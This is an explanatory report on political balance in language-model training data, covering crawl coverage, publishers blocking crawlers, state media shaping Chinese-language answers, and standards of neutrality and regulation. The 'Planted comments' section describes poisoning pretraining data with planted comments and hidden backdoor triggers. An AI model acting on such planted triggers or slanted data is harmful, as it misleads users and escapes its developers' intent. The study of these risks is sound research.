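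Selecting text for variety does not require a model of good writing. When Ma and colleagues chose half of a collection for its variety, a model trained on that half averaged 48.2% on seven language tests, against 47.7% for one trained on a random half. The gain is small, and the method offers much less protection against bad text because it can rate an unusual piece of spam as highly as an unusual opinion.

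Labelling keeps the text and adds information about it. A developer could put "motorists' forum, 2019" before a post, or a toxicity score before an insult, and later ask the model to write in the style of text with a low score. Li and colleagues tested two such methods on C4. On the test in the table above, toxicity fell from 41.4 to 22.0 with one method and 19.0 with the other, but on their second test it fell by a few points at most. Both methods also made the models somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

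Toxicity labels are only as accurate as the classifier that assigns them. If the classifier marks neutral sentences about transgender people as abusive, the model may learn to avoid the subject when someone asks for polite text. Labelling text by its source requires fewer judgements, but is less useful for controlling the model's behaviour. It also requires records that many web collections don't have.

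The remaining option is to include the text and correct the model's behaviour later. Pouget and colleagues trained image models first on worldwide data, then briefly on English captions. These models could match the English-only ones on standard Western tests while doing better on culturally diverse ones. Li and colleagues' steering experiments follow the same principle, using the unwanted text to make the correction.

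This approach keeps the most knowledge, but it makes safety depend on the correction. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which training against toxicity left the underlying mechanism in place, so further training could reactivate it. That risk may be acceptable for rude language or an unpopular political argument, which a model might need to recognise or explain. It is much harder to justify for a private address, because the model has no good use for the address and one failure is enough to reveal it.

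## Who writes the web and who tries to shape it

Even a developer who filtered nothing would have an uneven sample of what people think, because a crawl can only save what someone has published. Some people have no internet access, and many who have it never write about public issues. Publishers can block crawlers, and governments and campaigners can publish text in bulk.

### From residents to saved pages

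In a hypothetical city of 100,000 people, half usually drive and half usually take the bus. The invented figures below show how their posts about the congestion charge reach the web and then a crawl.

| | Drivers | Bus users |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Residents with internet access | 45,000 | 35,000 |
| Residents who post about the charge | 900 | 350 |
| Posts they write | 9,000 | 1,400 |
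| Posts that a crawler saves | 4,500 | 350 |

Bus users are half of the residents but write only 7% of the saved posts. Several smaller differences multiply to produce this gap. For example, bus users are somewhat less likely to be online, and those who are online are half as likely to post. A larger crawl wouldn't raise the 7% share unless people's habits changed too.

A few people may also write most of what a group posts. If 90 of the 900 drivers wrote 55 posts each and the rest wrote 5 each, there would still be 9,000 posts, but a tenth of the drivers would have written 55% of them.

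*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known argument that a dataset's size doesn't guarantee its diversity, because people with dominant views are the most likely to remain in the data at every stage. Young people and people in richer countries are more likely to have internet access. OpenAI collected training text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that only 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. Some people leave a site because of how it treats them. In several documented cases, Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the accounts that had sent them.

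Others write on sites that crawlers rarely reach. Some older people, for example, discuss age discrimination on blogs, and a crawler that follows links is less likely to find a blog that few other sites link to. Filters then remove some of the pages that crawlers do find. The word list used to filter the C4 dataset includes "twink", a word that gay men use about themselves, so it can remove pages written by and for them.

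The survey figures are old, and they describe who contributes, not what they write. Bender and colleagues also claim that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in English training data than in the population. That may be true, but they don't compare the views in a corpus with those in a survey. Their argument about participation is stronger because it relies only on the kind of multiplication in the table. They propose that developers choose what to put into a corpus, instead of collecting everything and removing the worst, and that developers collect only as much as they can document. In the invented city, this would mean going to the bus users and asking them.

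### People offline and languages with few pages

About 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, most of them in low- and middle-income countries, according to *Measuring digital development* (2025), an annual report from ITU, the UN telecommunications agency. ITU's *Year in review 2025* estimates that 6 billion were online, up from 5.8 billion a year earlier. More than a quarter of humanity therefore can't write for the web, although others can write about them.

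English was the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish with 6.0% and German with 5.9%, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). Counts that give each site one language overstate the lead of English, because many sites publish in several. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual, with an average of five languages each. At that rate, a hundred websites would have 160 language versions (85 + 15 × 5). If 49.5 of those sites are mainly in English, and up to 15 of the others also have an English version, English makes up 31% to 40% of the versions. This assumes that both surveys cover the same websites, which is only roughly true.

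The gaps are much larger for some languages with tens of millions of speakers. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report, takes its page shares from Common Crawl's official statistics for a 2026 crawl, though the 1.7 billion in its title is a rough, unchecked estimate. Gujarati has about 65.5 million native speakers, or 0.8% of the world's population, but only 0.0127% of the pages, which would be about 270,000 in a crawl of 2.1 billion. Amharic, with about 35 million native speakers, has 0.0046%. Many Gujarati speakers also write in Hindi or English, so their views are better represented than their language, but a model still has little chance to learn how people argue in Gujarati.

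Common Crawl is trying to narrow these gaps. Skrenta (2026) writes in the foundation's *Q2 2026 Update* that the dataset should be "representative of the open web" in language, community and culture. That goal is more modest than representing people, since a perfectly representative sample of the open web would still contain hardly any Gujarati. In a second project that goes further, Common Crawl has asked speakers of languages other than English to send in the addresses of websites they know, so that its crawler can start from those sites. This is a form of selection, but it makes the archive broader.

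### Publishers that block crawlers

A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid, or to stay away entirely. Compliance is voluntary, though Common Crawl says that its crawler, CCBot, complies. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared these files on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, using categories from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news sites for political leaning and accuracy. They also sent requests labelled as coming from two of Anthropic's crawlers, ClaudeBot and Anthropic-AI, and recorded which sites refused them.

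| | Reputable news | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt bars at least one AI crawler | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Average number of AI crawlers named | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| robots.txt bars CCBot, September 2023 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| robots.txt bars CCBot, May 2025 | 48.3% | 3.1% |
| Site refuses ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Site refuses both Anthropic crawlers | 16.9% | 9.8% |

Reputable sites and misinformation sites differ greatly in their written rules for crawlers, and this gap opened within two years. They differ much less in how often they actually block crawlers, and misinformation sites blocked ClaudeBot about as often as reputable ones did. The written rules matter more for corpora built from Common Crawl, because its crawler follows them.

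These rates can change a corpus considerably. Misinformation sites make up 17% of the sites in the study. If the May 2025 rates for CCBot applied to all 4,079 sites, about 1,742 reputable sites and 688 misinformation sites would remain open. Misinformation sites would then make up 28% of the open sites, even if nobody published any more misinformation.

The calculation counts sites, not text, and the list isn't a random sample of the web. Common Crawl's archive goes back many years, so developers can still use articles it saved before their publishers objected. Blocking therefore affects what models can learn about recent events more than about older ones. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues didn't examine any corpus, and they acknowledge that Media Bias/Fact Check relies on human judgement and mostly covers English-language sources.

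Many publishers block crawlers to sell their text instead. AI companies have signed licensing deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to BriefGlance's *AI's Hidden Bias* (2026). A licence can put a newspaper's articles back into the training data of the company that pays for it, but not into that of its competitors or of researchers who rely on the open web. Two developers who both describe their data as broad may therefore have very different news coverage.

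### Open access and the amount of text

BriefGlance covered a report by two American organisations, PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), on the day it came out. Their press release, *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026), announced that the largest single source of training data was skewed "along ideological and factual lines". BriefGlance described the skew as towards conservative and unreliable sources.

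The public affairs firm Dewey Square Group measured whether 153 American news and political websites were open to 27 AI crawlers. Sites rated "very low" for accuracy were about 90% accessible, and those rated "high" were less than 50% accessible. Far-right sites were nearly 80% accessible, and centre-left sites less than 40%. A larger study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found a similar pattern for accuracy, although both studies used ratings from the same organisation.

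But accessibility doesn't measure how much of a corpus comes from each group of outlets. If centre-left outlets have published 1,000 articles and let crawlers take 40%, and far-right outlets have published 100 and let crawlers take 80%, a crawler gets 400 centre-left articles and 80 far-right ones. The far right is twice as accessible, yet the corpus has five times as many centre-left articles. Blocking has still reduced the centre-left's lead, which would otherwise have been ten to one.

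Ceron and colleagues counted documents in actual corpora and found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in each. Their count by news outlet is the closest comparison with the February report. Politically slanted articles from left-leaning outlets made up 1.09% of Dolma 3, and those from right-leaning outlets made up 0.20%. In RefinedWeb, the figures were 1.34% and 0.22%.

The choice of outlets explains much of that difference. The list came from the most-visited American news outlets in 2019, and the researchers classed 74 as left-leaning and 20 as right-leaning. In Dolma 3, the left-leaning group had about 5.5 times as many articles as the right-leaning group, but it also had 3.7 times as many outlets, so the average left-leaning outlet contributed only about 1.5 times as many articles as the average right-leaning one. The count included only articles that the researchers' classifier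 had labelled left or right, so it depends partly on that classifier.

The two sets of findings are compatible. The access figures suggest that new crawls will contain a smaller share of centre-left and accurate news than they would if nobody blocked crawlers. These figures don't show that existing corpora lean to the right, and the document counts indicate that those corpora don't. Many of the crawls behind Dolma 3 also predate the widespread blocks. Neither measure is much use for judging the forums, blogs and company websites that supply far more text than news outlets do.

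### Government scripts in a Chinese corpus

Some publishers don't need to charge readers and want to reach as many people and machines as possible. Waight, Yang and colleagues point out in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026) that state-owned outlets often have no paywall, while independent newspapers increasingly restrict access. They ran six studies, starting with China, to test whether government control of the media influences language models.

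First, they collected examples of what they call state-coordinated media. These were 530,694 newspaper articles that they had traced to scripts written by the government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They then looked for similar wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. For each pair of documents they calculated

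similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / [√(Σ aᵢ²) √(Σ bᵢ²)],

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times that a particular sequence of five words appears in each document. If two documents each have 100 different sequences and share 20 of them, the similarity is 0.2, which was the threshold for a match.

About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Among documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

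Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were pages elsewhere that repeated the wording, so a developer who blocked official websites would miss most of the matches. Removing copies wouldn't solve the problem either. Copies had already been removed from CulturaX, and a page that quotes half an official article is not a full copy of it.

Waight and colleagues found about 41 matching documents for every one from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. This ratio exaggerates the contrast because it counts official wording wherever it appears but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia. When they searched for copies of Wikipedia articles in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1. The 1.64% figure is probably too low, though, because their collection covers only some of the ways the Chinese government shapes the media.

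Developers of commercial models rarely disclose what they train on, so the researchers tested whether these models had memorised official wording. They gave each model the first ten words of 1,000 phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This suggests that the models had probably seen state-coordinated text in training.

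### The effect of 6,400 documents

The strongest evidence that this text changes a model's answers comes from the third study, an experiment with Llama 2, an open model trained on very little Chinese. Waight and colleagues created separate versions by continuing its pretraining on one of three collections: articles scripted by the government, other articles from state-controlled media on similar topics, or general Chinese web pages. They then trained every version on the same English instructions. They used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version trained on no extra Chinese text.

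After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government in almost 80% of comparisons. All three collections raised this rate, but the scripted articles raised it most. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the model trained on 64,000 general web pages both answered that it was, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

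This is stronger evidence of cause than Ceron and colleagues' correlations, because the researchers changed the text and kept the rest of the training the same. The comparison with other state-controlled news also makes it unlikely that the topics alone produced the shift.

But 6,400 documents isn't a general threshold, because the model was trained on little other Chinese text that could outweigh them, and they came at the end of pretraining, when new text tends to have more influence. The 80% measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much. The researchers got similar results with Llama 3.1, but can't say how closely either experiment resembles the training of a commercial model.

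Training on text in simplified Chinese also changed answers in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and to a lesser extent Korean, which share some of its tokens. English answers changed too, but less.

### The same question in two languages

If commercial models have learned from state-coordinated text, they should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. The researchers translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language, and nine assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing which language each was originally written in. They chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so the Chinese answers weren't just more positive in general.

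With a model as the judge, the larger model from each company showed a bigger difference. The figure was 88.2% for Claude Opus compared with 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, and 84.0% for GPT-4o compared with 72.6% for GPT-3.5. A fifth study found the same pattern with real questions that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The researchers controlled the language of each question but not the training text, so they can say that the language changed the answer, but they can't tell from these results alone why it did. Ordinary Chinese writers might think better of their government than English-speaking writers do. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese, which patriotism wouldn't easily explain, though official foreign policy might. Censorship could also have contributed by removing criticism that would otherwise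 be online.

The sixth study covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, so its media should supply much of the text in that language. Waight and colleagues asked about each country in its own language and in English, and compared the results with a ranking of press freedom. The less free the press, the more favourable the local-language answers tended to be. Where the press was freest, answers in the two languages were similar or the local-language ones were slightly more critical.

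This result is correlational. Countries without a free press also differ in wealth, in how many of their citizens write online and in how much of their language a model has seen. The researchers ruled out some alternatives. For example, the pattern didn't appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, and it remained when they replaced English with Spanish or Chinese. They accept that no single study is decisive, but argue that media control best explains the six studies together. The Llama experiment makes that explanation plausible for China, but they ran no similar experiment for the other countries.

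Waight and colleagues have since repeated the tests of memorisation, language and press freedom on current models, with results on a companion website. The newer models completed official phrases much more often than the older ones, and all of the newer models still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, press freedom and favourable answers in the local language had a correlation of −0.89. The pattern has therefore persisted through two years of new models, but the repeated tests add no new evidence about its cause.

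It did show that training text isn't the only route for political influence. Of nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. A difference between Chinese and English text can't explain the English result. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, and its training choices or the Chinese government's rules for AI companies could explain that result.

### Planted comments

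People without a government's resources can also try to place text in a corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated posting comments on other people's websites to test whether the comments could survive crawling and filtering. Only a small fraction would reach the finished corpus, but so many pages accept comments that they could still affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes.

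Small models trained on such text favored one company over its rival. Post-training removed most of the effect in the larger of these models, even though it didn't target the planted claims. The study used one developer's filters and no model larger than 1.3 billion parameters, so the risk to a large commercial assistant is uncertain.

A larger corpus doesn't necessarily protect a model from planted text. Graf and colleagues cite earlier research on planting a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes a model misbehave whenever it appears. The number of documents needed hardly changed with the size of the corpus. Planting a general opinion is different, because the model usually has other text on the same subject to learn from.

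Developers could remove comments or filter them separately from the rest of the page. But people without a website or a newspaper column use comment sections to reply to those who have one. Removing all comments would protect the corpus from a campaign, and would also delete the motorists' objections to a newspaper's editorial.

### When more sources dilute an influence

Let s be the share of state-coordinated text among the documents on some subject, and f its share in a new source. If the new source makes up a fraction m of the enlarged collection, the share becomes

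s′ = (1 − m)s + mf.

Adding documents to a dataset lowers the share that repeat official wording only if such documents are less common among the new ones than the existing ones. For example, if 240 of 1,000 Chinese documents about a political leader repeat official wording, adding 1,000 from independent outlets, where 2% of documents repeat it, lowers the share from 24% to 13%. Adding 1,000 from sites that repost the news, where 40% of documents repeat it, instead raises the share from 24% to 32%. The second addition might look broader because it could bring in hundreds of new websites, even though many of them copy from the same source.

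The new text also has to be relevant to the questions people ask. A million English documents about football would make official wording a smaller share of the corpus, but would hardly affect what a model has learned to write in Chinese about the Communist Party. Commercial models learn mostly from English, yet their Chinese answers were more favourable to the government than their English ones.

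Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence on a model when it publishes a lot, words its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is scarce in the corpus and largely confined to one country. This influence needn't be harmful. They found signs of a similar effect in a smaller study of official vaccination schedules, where many parents would want a model to repeat the government's wording.

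If a neglected language has few web pages, a single ministry or broadcaster could supply much of its text. A model trained on everything available would then learn the government's account of the country along with the language. Speakers who send website addresses to Common Crawl could offset this by naming independent sites, but only if such sites exist and their owners allow the crawler in.

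## What balanced data would be and who decides

A developer can dilute a government's influence on a corpus by adding independent websites, but has to decide how far to go. That decision needs a standard of balance, a rule for how much weight each viewpoint should get. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no such standard can be free of politics, because moderate opinions are political positions too and staying silent tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. They still think a developer can be more or less neutral, so the standards on offer are worth comparing.

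### Four standards of balance

Suppose a city has tried a congestion charge. People disagree about whether the trial reduced traffic, a factual question, and whether it is fair to charge people for driving into the centre, a moral one. Nine of the ten studies of the trial found that traffic fell. Among residents, 60% believe that traffic fell and 70% think the charge is fair. The table shows how much weight four standards would give to "yes".

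| Standard | Did the trial reduce traffic? | Is the charge fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per side | 50% | 50% |
| Number of holders | 60% | 70% |
| Evidence | 90% or more | No figure |
| Approval by each side | Depends on ratings | Depends on ratings |

Equal weight per side is the easiest standard to apply, since it needs neither a survey nor an expert. It gives both camps equal respect on the moral question, but on the factual question it gives a single dissenting study as much weight as the nine others combined. It also gives a side more weight if the developer splits it in two, as with the £10 and £11 charges.

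Weighting by the number of holders suits a model that has to describe public opinion. On the traffic question, though, it gives a mistaken belief more weight the more people share it. The developer also has to choose whose opinions count, which Wu and Bodhwani treat as a separate decision from what the model should do with those opinions. Suppose that only 20% of the commuters who drive in from outside the city think the charge is fair. If residents make up a fraction w of the people who count, the share who think it fair is

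0.7w + 0.2(1 − w).

Counting residents alone gives 70%. Counting equal numbers of residents and commuters gives 45%, which turns the majority into a minority.

Weighting by evidence makes most sense on the traffic question, but even there the right figure isn't obvious. Nine studies out of ten is 90%. Yet suppose each study had an 80% chance of being right, their errors were independent, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. The odds that traffic fell would then be

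(0.8 / 0.2)⁹ × (0.2 / 0.8) = 4⁸ = 65,536 to 1.

A corpus weighted by those odds would almost exclude the dissenting study, and a model trained on it might be unable to explain what the dispute was about. But if the nine studies all relied on the same traffic counters, they might deserve no more weight than one study, and the odds would be even. So somebody has to judge how good the studies are and how much they depend on one another. On the moral question, evidence can establish who pays the charge and who benefits from it, but not how much of a burden on drivers would be justified to make the air cleaner.

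### Approval by each side

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes that people on each side of a controversy judge whether an AI's answer about it is neutral. Under this standard, which Stray calls maximum equal approval, an answer should win approval from as many people as possible on each side, and from the same percentage of both. To approve, a person only has to agree that the answer fairly includes their view among others. Stray sees the standard as a measurable version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

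Suppose supporters and opponents of the congestion charge rate four answers to the question of whether it is fair.

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Argues that the charge is fair | 80% | 45% |
| Argues that it is unfair | 40% | 78% |
| Declines to answer | 50% | 50% |
| Gives the best case for each side | 68% | 66% |

A refusal gets equal approval from both sides, but both prefer the answer that gives both cases, so the standard rules out refusing. Among the other three answers, switching from any one to another lowers approval on one side. The standard selects the answer that gives both cases because it has the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval rates.

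In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 20 American disputes about values, such as abortion and gun control. They took 200 questions from Reddit, some neutral and some heated, and collected eight answers to each. Five were the default answers of different models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: one for each side, and one with a short paragraph for each. Then 7,434 people each gave their positions on four issues and rated one answer per issue. The table gives average approval for some of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

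| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, both cases | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Adding the opposing case to a one-sided answer lowered approval from the side it favored by only about 0.06. The answer with both cases came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. Approval of Grok's default answers was just as even, but on 19 issues some other answer got at least as much approval from both sides and more from one. An answer can therefore get even approval and still be poor.

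Some cases were harder than the averages suggest. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer included the liberal case as well as their own. One participant rejected the exercise for school vouchers, writing "There are not two sides of this coin". Participants also rated an answer that argued only for their own position as slightly fairer than one that gave both cases. One side's approval is therefore poor evidence of balance, so the standard needs ratings from both sides.

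Stray and colleagues left out purely factual questions. They expect their standard to favour accuracy, because each side should object to misleading arguments from the other, but they haven't tested this. On the traffic question, both sides might approve of an answer that reports all ten studies and explains why one differs. But if opponents of the charge won't accept the nine studies, both sides might instead approve of an answer that calls the matter undecided.

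Someone must also decide which positions count as sides. Stray would include those that many people hold or that have consequences for many people. An answer to an ordinary question about the shape of the earth doesn't need to include the case that it is flat, but Stray would include it if the user believed it or if a policy depended on it. Stray and colleagues mention a more formal rule, under which an answer with room for k positions gives a place to any like-minded group with at least 1/k of the population. In a city of 100,000 people, 22,000 residents who want to ban private cars would be guaranteed a place in an answer with room for five positions, but not in one with room for four.

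Equal approval favours small groups, because a side with 10% of the population counts as much as a side with 90%. Critics of formal equality object that treating unequal sides alike preserves the stronger side's advantage. Stray and colleagues reply that the weaker side is often the smaller one, so their standard helps it, and that people disagree about which side has more power. This reply is less convincing when a powerful group is small, such as a few companies that want to keep a profitable practice legal.

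### From answers to data

Stray's standard applies to answers and doesn't transfer easily to a corpus. A good answer to a contested question contains both cases, but many of the best sources contain only one. Suppose a driver's essay against the charge is approved by 80% of the charge's opponents and 20% of its supporters. A cyclist's essay in favour has the reverse figures. A filter that kept only texts with at least 50% approval from each side would delete both essays and might keep the council's summary. The corpus would lose arguments made by people who believe them, which Mill thought everyone should hear.

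A developer could instead assess the collection as a whole by asking panels from both sides to read a random sample of the texts about the charge. Each panel would judge whether the sample contains its side's reasons in a form it recognises. This might work for one dispute, but a pretraining corpus covers too many for panels to check. Even if both panels approved the data, post-training could still suppress one side's case in the model's answers.

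The most direct test would be to train models on several candidate corpora, give them identical post-training, and choose the corpus whose model gets the highest equal approval. This would be expensive, and the post-training might affect the ratings much more than the corpus did. Stray suggests a cheaper way to use the standard: train a second model to predict each side's approval, then use its predictions to improve the first model's answers. That would make equal approval a target for post-training and leave the pretraining corpus unchanged.

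The standard also requires information about what people believe. Stray warns that training data will represent some positions better than others, and that someone could plant text to make a fringe position look popular. A developer who used the training data to decide which sides to include would distort the test of balance in the same ways. Surveys would be a safer source, at least for the questions they cover.

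### False balance

False balance means presenting positions as equally credible when the evidence strongly favours one of them. The best-known study, Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004), examined 636 articles about global warming from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation explained it. By then, major scientific assessments had concluded that humans were contributing. The Boykoffs argued that journalists had misinformed readers by following a professional norm of quoting both sides.

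If a developer gave equal weight to each side of every factual dispute in a training corpus, next-token prediction would train the model to treat settled questions as open. Counting documents by side might not reveal the problem, because a classifier could label as neutral an article that quotes one scientist and one sceptic. A corpus full of such articles would seem balanced.

False balance is harder to define for moral questions. Evidence about what causes warming doesn't determine how much people today should pay to protect those who will live in a century. An answer can give both sides of a dispute over a carbon tax without false balance, even if one side is wrong about climate science, as long as it corrects the science. It would be falsely balanced if it presented the mistaken science as a respectable reason to oppose the tax.

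Judgements of evidence can be partisan too. Stray and colleagues point out that people disagree about which sources and methods are credible, and suspect that most factual disputes are about sources and interpretation. Fisher and colleagues warn that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a developer who pursues neutrality may have to include worse information. But people on the side judged to have worse information would probably consider that judgement biased.

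This reply justifies caution about who judges the evidence, but it doesn't make all factual claims equally credible. The newspapers could have relied on published assessments whose methods anyone could criticise. A developer can likewise use weighting by evidence only for narrow factual questions, publish its criteria for including studies, and apply them before looking at the studies' results. Keeping some dissenting texts in the corpus would also help if the experts turned out to be wrong, because the model could still describe the dissenting arguments, even if its answers gave them little weight.

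### General rules and individual judgements

Including everything would not avoid these judgements, because text has no natural proportions before someone decides how to collect and count it. The proportions depend on where a crawler starts, whether the developer removes copies, and whether a long text counts for more than a short one. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* notes more broadly that people make countless decisions about data whenever they design these systems.

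Still, choosing a general rule leaves less room for favouritism than judging each view. Suppose a team has 10,000 texts about the congestion charge. An editor who approves them one at a time makes 10,000 decisions and can see the author's position each time, while a team that removes duplicates and drops texts of 50 words or fewer makes only two. Those rules may favour one side, but the team can't make an exception for a text it likes without breaking them, and an outsider with the same texts can check the result. Supporters of broad data can reasonably prefer such rules, even if the resulting corpus isn't neutral.

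This advantage shrinks if the team sees the political result before choosing the rules. Five optional filters give 32 possible combinations. If the share of "yes" ranges from 55% to 77% across them, the team can pick a figure it likes and truthfully say that it never judged any opinion. Fixing the rules in advance would prevent this, and publishing the results of the rejected combinations would at least expose it.

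Ceron and colleagues found very similar political stances in separately built corpora, which is some evidence that ordinary differences between rules have had modest political effects. The similarity could also mean that all the teams started with the same imbalances in what people publish. The finding covers only rules that weren't designed to change a corpus's politics, so a developer who tried to do that might well succeed.

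### Who makes the choices now

Developers make most of these decisions, often without publishing them. They also decide how the finished model should discuss politics. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic described its efforts to train its chatbot Claude for "political even-handedness" just as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic wanted Claude to treat competing viewpoints with equal depth.

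Owners of text control a smaller part of the process, by blocking crawlers or licensing their archives. They bargain mostly over money and control, and have no particular reason to care whether the buyer's corpus is balanced.

Some communities have built corpora themselves. BigScience, an international project in 2021 and 2022, brought together more than a thousand researchers to train an open multilingual model called BLOOM. Participants proposed and documented sources in many languages, and fluent speakers helped set the filters. The resulting corpus, ROOTS, covered 46 human languages. About 62% of it came from sources that participants had selected, and the rest came from a filtered web crawl. Even so, about 30% of the text was in English, and Africa's Niger-Congo languages together made up less than 0.1%. Participants could choose only from text that had already been written and digitised.

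Other communities have emphasized control more. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media collected recordings from speakers of te reo Māori to build speech technology, and kept the right to decide who could use them. This gives speakers a say in what happens to their language, but it may keep the language out of widely used models, so a community may have to choose between control and representation.

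### American rules on answers

Governments have also begun to set standards for "unbiased AI", which may apply to a model's data, its answers or both. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), is mainly about answers. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that developers have built to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The order mentions training data only when it defines a language model as one trained on "vast, diverse datasets", and it sets no test of diversity.

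Under the order, developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. This ban wouldn't seem to cover a slant that a model picked up from the web by accident. But the order also requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", with no exception for accidents, so its effect on an inherited slant is unclear. The order's only example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), so its definition of neutrality looks partisan to people who support DEI policies.

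The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, issued guidance on the order in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the ban on ideological dogmas but drops the reference to DEI. Agencies must ask sellers for basic documents, including summary cards about the model, the system or the data. OMB notes that few sellers produce all three, so an agency might learn nothing about the data. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests and for information about actions in pretraining and post-training that affect factual accuracy. OMB does not require any particular mix of viewpoints.

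Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance will lapse in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The Department of Energy has since issued its own mandatory policies to carry out the guidance (DOE, 2026). In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and subjecting existing contracts to little scrutiny.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has proposed stricter terms. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, a March 2026 draft required contractors only to make commercial efforts to ensure that a system followed the principles, while the June draft required them to ensure it. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* adds that contractors would have to ensure that models were "developed and monitored" under the principles. That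 wording could cover the choice of training data, though the principles themselves describe a model's answers. CGP (2026), a contractors' group, objected that most of its members use or integrate other companies' models and can't guarantee that those models are neutral.

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, proposed a policy that would reach beyond government purchases. Under its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company could be deceiving consumers if it secretly steered its system's answers for ideological reasons. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) quotes the draft's example of a company that trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct supposed historical injustices. Training is therefore relevant when it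 leads to misleading answers, but the draft does not require a balanced corpus. The FTC took comments until 31 July.

According to the law firm Reed Smith, a company could avoid deception under the FTC's proposal by repeatedly and clearly disclosing that its system puts other goals ahead of what users expect. The proposal also targets state laws. The FTC argues that Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems could push companies to distort their systems' answers, and that complying with a state law would be no defence. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the FTC of treating every attempt to reduce bias as a loss of accuracy.

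In the nurse example, moving a model from 97% "she" to the true figure of 88% makes it more accurate, while moving it on to 50% gives up accuracy for equal treatment. NCLC's complaint is convincing for the first kind of correction, and the FTC's worry has some basis for the second. Under a rule that refers only to "accuracy", someone would still have to decide which kind of correction a company had made.

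### European and Chinese rules on data

The European Union's AI Act regulates data more directly. Under Article 10, the training data for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Developers must check it for biases that could harm people's rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article doesn't require a balance of political opinion, and a general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because people ask it about politics. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these rules, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

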